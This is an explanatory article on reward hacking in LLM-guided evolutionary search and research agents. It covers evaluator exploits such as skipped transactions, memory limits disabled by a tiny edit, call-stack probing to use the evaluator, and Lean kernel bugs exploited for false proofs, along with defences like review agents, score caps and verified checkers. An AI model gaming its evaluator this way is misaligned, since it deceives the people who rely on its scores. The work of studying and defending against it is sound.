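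A program that exploits the evaluator to inflate its score soon becomes a parent, and the exploit can then spread through the population. Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, draws 70 percent of parents from the top fifth of the population by score and keeps at most five programs on each island. If it selects parents within an island, the top fifth is a single program, so one exploit would be the parent of about 70 percent of the island's new candidates. Candidates that inherit the exploit also outscore the genuine programs and soon replace them. Vesper regularly copies the best programs to neighbouring islands, which can spread the exploit further.

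In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the logs of 600 runs. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator measured speed but did not check that the schedule included every transaction, and some programs scheduled only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same inflated score.

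The exploit was the top-scoring program in only 3 of the 120 runs on this task, but at that rate the best of 40 runs will be an exploit about 64 percent of the time. With one search method, the best evolved program appeared to score 5.06 times as high as the best program the model wrote without evolution. The ratio fell to 1.02 after Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and required all 300 transactions.

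An exploit can also replace a good candidate. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for ways to save memory in language models, which store intermediate results for every piece of text they have read. Each program was supposed to delete more than 80 percent of these results and choose which ones to keep. In one run, a program from round 1,073 scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' own method. By round 1,264, a program that deleted nothing had replaced it, scoring about 95.6, practically the same as a model with its full memory.

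The exploit was a few missing characters. The original line sorted the stored results and returned the most important ones, but the new line returned them all. Two earlier runs had ended with the same exploit and a score of 95.6. When the researchers restored the characters and enforced the limit, those programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

Comments in the code marked this line as off-limits, but the search software didn't enforce them and the prompt didn't mention them. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends small edits instead of rewriting whole files, because full rewrites led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking. That advice would not have helped here, because the hack needed only a tiny edit.

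### Removing suspects from the parent pool

Vesper tries to stop exploits from spreading by having a second agent read each candidate after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that the candidate exploits the evaluator, Vesper excludes it from the pool of possible parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the 26-circle packing problem with the same budget of 40 million tokens for every run. Some agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the best valid sum of radii from two runs:

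| Model | Database | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the review improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid score was never higher with the review than without it. The runs with review produced fewer candidates, for example 338 instead of 452 for the stronger model without the database. The weaker model produced no exploits, so for that model the review only reduced the number of candidates. With two runs per setting, small differences are weak evidence.

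The review did change which candidate scored highest. The stronger model's highest recorded score belonged to a real packing when the review was used. In the unreviewed runs, the impossible scores described earlier ranked first, and the researchers had to discard every score above 3 afterwards. Those runs still found excellent packings, so an exploit does not always prevent a search from finding good solutions.

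A reviewer can accept an exploit or reject a genuine candidate. If it misses 5 percent of exploits and a run produces 30, the chance that at least one gets through is about 79 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. Any exploit that gets through can then become a parent. When the reviewer rejects a genuine candidate, the search loses all of that candidate's possible descendants. Unusual methods are the most likely to be wrongly rejected, and a breakthrough may well look unusual. Even two reviewers may not settle whether a candidate is genuine, as the disagreements over GPU kernels in the previous section showed.

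### CloudCast and the cost of a score cap

An easier remedy is to discard scores that look too good. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, October 2026) used this remedy on CloudCast, a task that asks for a program to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers. Some of the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote searched the call stack, which lists the functions currently running, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner", instead of planning the transfers from the information provided. They then tried to use the evaluator's functions to score different plans and return the best one. Such a program is useless to a customer because it needs an evaluator running in the background.

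Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored more than 0.015. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore discarded everything above 0.015. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars, so one can work out what this rule excludes:

- a score of 0.01 means a cost of 1/0.01 − 1 = $99;
- a score of 0.015 means a cost of 1/0.015 − 1 ≈ $65.67.

The filter would therefore reject any legitimate program that lowered the score by more than about a third, the kind of discovery the search is meant to find. It would also accept an exploit that scored 0.012. Because the researchers applied the filter after the search, it could not stop exploits from serving as parents.

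The cap of 3 in the circle problem is much safer than the CloudCast cap, because no valid packing can reach 3. The CloudCast cap reflects only how well earlier programs had done. A score above a cap based on earlier results is a good reason to inspect the program, but not to discard it.

Oved and colleagues found a different exploit in CloudCast, where the evaluator calculated the cost from prices that the program had supplied. Rerunning such a program gives the same false cost, so inspection has to include a comparison of the supplied prices with those of the actual network. They exposed the exploit this way.

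Restricting what the search can change, as Google's engineers did, has a similar drawback. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, searched for faster ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. Their evaluator replaces the candidate's loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors, with its own, so a candidate can't pass by redefining the errors. Jin and colleagues accept that this also prevents the search from finding a better loss function.

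### Selecting by the hidden score

Researchers can also use a hidden score to select search agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code over eight days. Each new version worked on a set of tasks and saw only the public scores. The system kept the new version only if its solutions had better hidden scores than the best earlier version's.

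The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernel tasks, which had not been used for selection. The original agent hacked in 55 percent of 38 test cases, an intermediate version in 39 percent and the final version in 32 percent. The company's own human-built agent hacked in 39 percent. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging but, with so few cases, far from conclusive. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden tests will score its solution. They ruled out another new feature, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

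In this system, the agents working on the tasks cannot see the hidden score, but the outer search uses it to compare up to 100 versions and can therefore overfit to it. For this reason, Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four other benchmarks that were not used to select it, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all four.

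## Which evaluator properties separate the cases

Some of the evaluators described so far led to results that have lasted, and others rewarded exploits. The table compares nine cases on six properties that might explain the difference. "Partly" in the isolation column means the candidates are programs, which could in principle interfere with the evaluator, but the evaluator needs only the data they return.

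| Case | Complete check | Exact arithmetic | Candidate isolated | Wrong answers excluded from search | Score is the goal | Recheck of the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, fewest multiplications | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Anyone, in seconds | Valid records |
| AlphaDev, sorting 3 to 5 items | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No (program length) | Published exhaustive tests | Correct routines, modest gains |
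| FunSearch, cap sets | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Anyone, in seconds | Record still stands |
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | Yes | Yes, after rounding | Partly | No | Yes | Anyone, in seconds | Record still stands |
| FunSearch, bin packing | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No (sample lists) | Outside tests on other lists | Good only on similar lists |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | No | No | Partly | Yes | No (simulated waste) | New workloads, then live machines | Gain held up |
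| AlphaEvolve, first polygon checker | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes, apart from the tolerance | The researchers | Exploit |
| AlphaEvolve, first triangle-density score | No | No | Partly | No | No (estimated area) | Known answer | Exploit |
| AI CUDA Engineer | No | No | No | No | Yes (speed) | Outsiders, after release | Exploit |

The winning candidates were correct in all four cases with a complete and exact check. The check for the scheduling rule was neither complete nor exact, and the rule still worked, though Google needed live measurements to confirm that. Nine well-known cases aren't enough to separate the effects of six properties that tend to occur together, so comparisons that change only one or two properties are more informative.

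### Complete checks and exact arithmetic

FunSearch used the same loop for cap sets and bin packing, but its evaluator could check a cap set completely and could test a packing rule only on sample lists. The 512-point cap set record still stands, and the Weibull packing rule came last on every dataset in a wider test.

A complete check is neither sufficient nor necessary. AlphaEvolve's first polygon checker tested every vertex and still accepted false solutions. The scheduling rule was scored only on past workloads, but its gain carried over because later workloads were similar enough.

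A check may also be complete only under an assumption about the candidates. Testing all 13 possible orderings of three numbers is enough for a routine made only of signed comparisons and moves. Neri's 15-instruction routine would pass all 13 tests if they used positive numbers, but it fails on negative ones.

One AlphaTensor experiment is close to a controlled test of the effect of requiring exact arithmetic. When the researchers deliberately accepted approximate solutions instead of requiring exact ones, the same system found a way to multiply a 2×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix approximately with 10 scalar multiplications, one fewer than the minimum for an exact algorithm.

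If an evaluator has to allow a tolerance, its designer needs a way to turn every accepted candidate into an exact solution with a known loss of score. Such a correction exists for circle packing, but not for AlphaEvolve's crowded polygons.

Exact arithmetic is not enough to show that a result generalizes: FunSearch's evaluator counted bins exactly, but the count did not show how a heuristic would perform on other kinds of item list. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, states more generally that passing a test or proof check supports only the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints.

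### Isolation and restricted search

The AI CUDA Engineer's exploit needed access to memory that held the right answer, and many later kernel exploits needed access to the clock. Ishibashi and colleagues provide a comparison that bears on access to the evaluator's code. They gave the model gpt-5.2-codex the same circle-packing task and the same budget of 40 million tokens in two systems:

| | OpenEvolve | Vesper, without review or database |
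|---|---|---|
| How the model works | One reply per prompt | An agent that reads files, runs code and revises it |
| Access to the evaluation code | Only what the prompt contains | Can open the files |
| Candidates per run | 1,510 | 452 |
| Highest recorded score | 2.541 | Above 10¹⁰ |

OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, produced over three times as many candidates as Vesper, and none had an impossible score. This fits the idea that access to the evaluator encourages exploits. But Vesper's agents also used about 3.4 times as many tokens on each candidate and could test their work, so access may not fully explain the difference.

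Isolation is not sufficient to prevent invalid results. AlphaEvolve got below Razborov's curve even though it submitted only lists of numbers, because the evaluator's formula for the area was wrong. Isolation isn't necessary when the evaluator can check the output directly, as with FunSearch's cap sets.

Another defence is to restrict the search to valid candidates, as Google's engineers did for job scheduling. Valid candidates can still be poor, though. For example, FunSearch's Weibull rule always produces a legal packing, but a very wasteful one on unfamiliar lists. AlphaTensor worked without this restriction because an unfinished game never counted as an algorithm.

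### Scores that stand in for the goal

Users usually want a faster GPU kernel because they want a faster program, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, nearly three quarters of the kernel optimisations sped up the kernel without making training faster. Program length was also an unreliable guide to speed in AlphaDev's results, since shorter programs were faster for fixed-length sorting but often slower for lists of up to five items.

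However, a stand-in can be the better guide during a search. The mutually touching cylinders problem asks for an arrangement that maximises the number of touching pairs. Seven cylinders form 21 pairs, and an arrangement in which every pair narrowly misses would score zero, the same as a random one. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances instead, which made the search faster and more successful. A stand-in is much less risky when a separate check decides whether to accept the final result.

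Scoring the goal directly isn't enough either. The AI CUDA Engineer was meant to produce fast kernels and scored them on speed, but its harness accepted kernels that hadn't performed the required computation.

### How selection turns noise into gains

A search can report false gains even if no candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose it times N candidates that are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The search picks the candidate whose error makes it look fastest.

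The chance that one error exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), ignoring a factor that changes slowly. Among N candidates, the largest error is therefore close to the value of t at which this chance equals 1/N. Solving for t gives

expected false gain ≈ σ√(2 ln N).

The formula is accurate only for very large N and is somewhat too high for smaller N. Here are the values for σ = 2 percent:

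| Candidates | Formula | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5% | 9.7% |

A search over 10,000 candidates shows a gain of close to 8 percent even when there is no real gain. The first hundred candidates alone produce 5 percent. Many of the real speedups in earlier sections are no larger than these false gains, including AlphaDev's 4 to 6 percent on variable-length sorting.

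The remedy is to measure the winner again and discard the old measurement. The new error is independent of the selection, so the expected gain falls from 7.7 percent to zero. A single new measurement can still be off by about 2 percent, but the average of 16 new measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5 percent.

Selecting again on the new measurements brings the problem back. If an engineer times each of the best 100 candidates once more and reports the fastest, the false gain is again about 5 percent. Timing each of them 100 times and comparing the averages reduces the false gain to 0.5 percent.

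Usually some candidates really are faster. If their true speeds have a standard deviation of 1 percent and σ is still 2 percent, the measured speeds have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 percent. The best of 10,000 then looks about 8.6 percent faster than average. True differences account for 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth, of the variance, so on average only a fifth of this gain is real, and a fresh measurement should show about 1.7 percent.

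Noise can also hide real discoveries. Once a lucky measurement has set a record of 7.7 percent, a candidate that is truly 3 percent faster needs a favorable error of at least 4.7 points to beat it, which has about a 1 percent chance of happening. Remeasuring the winner at the end corrects the reported gain but doesn't recover the better candidates that the search rejected, so a long search should also remeasure its current leaders.

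Real timing errors are rarely normal or fully independent, so these figures are only a guide. Exact scores avoid the problem. A cap set has the same size every time someone counts it, so picking the best of a million candidates doesn't make the score less reliable.

An independent recheck has to change something that the exploit depends on. The programmer main_horse changed the order in which the programs ran. Oved and colleagues required all 300 transactions, which reduced an apparent advantage from 5.06 to 1.02. Repeating the timing in the same harness isn't enough, because a kernel that returns leftover memory will probably do so again, and the average of 100 runs will be just as wrong.

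A recheck can share the original test's weakness. The hinge-loss kernel passed Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests because those tests rescaled the same random table. When the original check is complete and exact, a recheck is not strictly necessary, but it protects against bugs in the checking program.

### Rival explanations

AlphaTensor's moves were lists of small numbers, which can't change a clock or read memory. A GPU kernel can do both, and this explains much of what went wrong with kernels. It can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaEvolve's records also came from programs, and its polygon and triangle exploits did not need to interfere with the evaluator's code.

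The laboratories also differed in how carefully they checked results before publication. DeepMind's researchers noticed the impossible area under Razborov's curve and repaired the evaluator, while Sakana published a 147-fold speedup that simple arithmetic shows is implausible. With more checking, Sakana might have announced modest gains without outsiders hearing of the exploit. Careful review affects which exploits become public, but it comes after a flawed evaluator has already rewarded them during the search.

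Failures at other laboratories may never have become public. Companies have little reason to describe a search that produced only exploits, and most papers concentrate on problems where the method worked. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, set out to report every problem they tried, including some they attempted only briefly. Their paper shows that a system with many valid records also exploits weak evaluators, but a sample of 67 problems chosen by experts isn't enough to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

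Stronger models may be better at finding loopholes, as the circle-packing runs suggest. A flaw in an evaluator might therefore go unnoticed for years until a better model searches against it.

The best way to weigh these explanations is to keep the search system or the candidates the same and change the evaluator:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on triangle densities | System and problem | Straight lines replaced by guaranteed bounds | Impossible areas, then Razborov's curve |
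| AlphaEvolve on polygons | System and problem | Penalty for crowded points | False solutions, then only known results |
| AlphaTensor on small matrices | System and problem | Approximations allowed | 11 multiplications, then 10 |
| GPT-5.5 on KernelBench | Model and tasks | Fairer baseline and hidden tests | Average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88 |
| FunSearch on cap sets and bin packing | System | Problem and evaluator | Lasting record, then rules with limited use |

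The triangle-density case is the strongest evidence for the evaluator's role, because the same researchers used the same system on the same problem and the exploit disappeared after the evaluator was repaired. The FunSearch comparison is weaker because the problem changed too. Comparing AlphaEvolve with the AI CUDA Engineer is weaker still, since the company, models, tasks and budget all differ. Sakana's circle packing shares only the company with the AI CUDA Engineer, because it used a different system, ShinkaEvolve.

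### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

Proof checkers are the strongest evaluators in use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Examples include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

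In Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, unlike the equations for one matrix size. Checking it requires no timing or numerical tolerance, and the result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

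No person could have checked so much text in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean:

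- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not a different one?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

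Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules in the library. The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the desired conclusion was not added as an axiom. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered their definitions to make the theorem easier. An independent checker, nanoda, went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

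These proof checks have several of the properties in the first table. They are complete and exact, the proof can be exported as data and rechecked separately, and the search did not write the statement being proved. However, a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole proof guides a search poorly because it doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Dividing the proof into thousands of smaller results gives the search more frequent feedback.

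### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose someone formalises the claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" using these numbers. The claim is true in ordinary arithmetic, but a search can refute the formal version with a = 2 and b = 3. Lean would correctly accept the refutation.

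Formal code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem, though the mismatch is not an exploit.

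*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes another mismatch, in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which model fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's check supports the formal theorem but not the written argument.

If people have already translated a theorem faithfully into a formal language, an AI can look for any formal proof of it. Translating a whole text, with its definitions and arguments intact, is much harder. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose has been shown to be, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop and which no program can solve.

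This result applies to mathematical texts in general, and experts can still agree on one short statement. That agreement is usually enough for a discovery search. The Riemann proof avoids the mismatch because there is no written argument for it to match, although mathematicians still have to work out why the theorem is true.

### Bugs in the proof checker

The other gap is in the checking program. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The checking program's kernel accepted it, although it was invalid.

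de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the bug. For certain nested definitions, the kernel builds a helper definition and checks that. Some parameters disappeared from the helper, so the kernel never checked them. By hiding an invalid expression there, a program could make the kernel accept a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

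The disproof also passed nanoda, through an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the exploit worked even with comparator, the standard tool for confirming that a proof matches a trusted statement. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its design copied that part of the kernel's. Checkers that share code or ideas therefore provide less protection than their number suggests.

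More bugs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes one in the part of the kernel that decides whether two expressions are equal. The kernel cached earlier results and chained them, so the result for one pair could depend on which pairs it had compared before. Researchers at OpenAI found the bug with internal models, and an agent then used it to build two false proofs. Sakana's harness had a similar weakness, since its result for a GPU kernel depended on what had run earlier.

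Nanoda rejected both of these false proofs but accepted another based on a different bug. The two rejections partly answer Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (late July 2026), which objected that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. The August examples came from deliberate bug hunting, but they show that a second checker can help.

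Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A formal proof shows that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the false Collatz disproof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for routine use.

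The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so the developers translated the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof through. The Riemann proof passed both. This assurance is partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, but exploiting this would require an error in the official kernel that hides a matching error in con-leche.

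Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports seeing no AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Training could change that, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded when Lean accepts a false one.

Two specialists in formal methods have made a public $256 bet on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. One expects that, within a year, someone will publish such a proof that passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers and takes them at least 48 hours to expose. The false Collatz disproof would not have qualified, because reviewers could see the cheating.

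The bettor who expects this argues that training against checkable rewards regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong reasons to train on Lean. The other bettor also expects more bugs and cheating but thinks experts would notice quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle and require unusual code. The exported proof is also inert data, so experts can examine it with many different tools without running the program that produced it.

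The bet also covers proofs of subtly wrong statements, which makes the pessimistic side more plausible. Con-leche can rule out a class of kernel bugs, but it can't determine what a mathematician meant by a definition. Many people have already examined the formal statement of a well-known conjecture, but a new result may depend on dozens of definitions that an AI wrote the same week, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.
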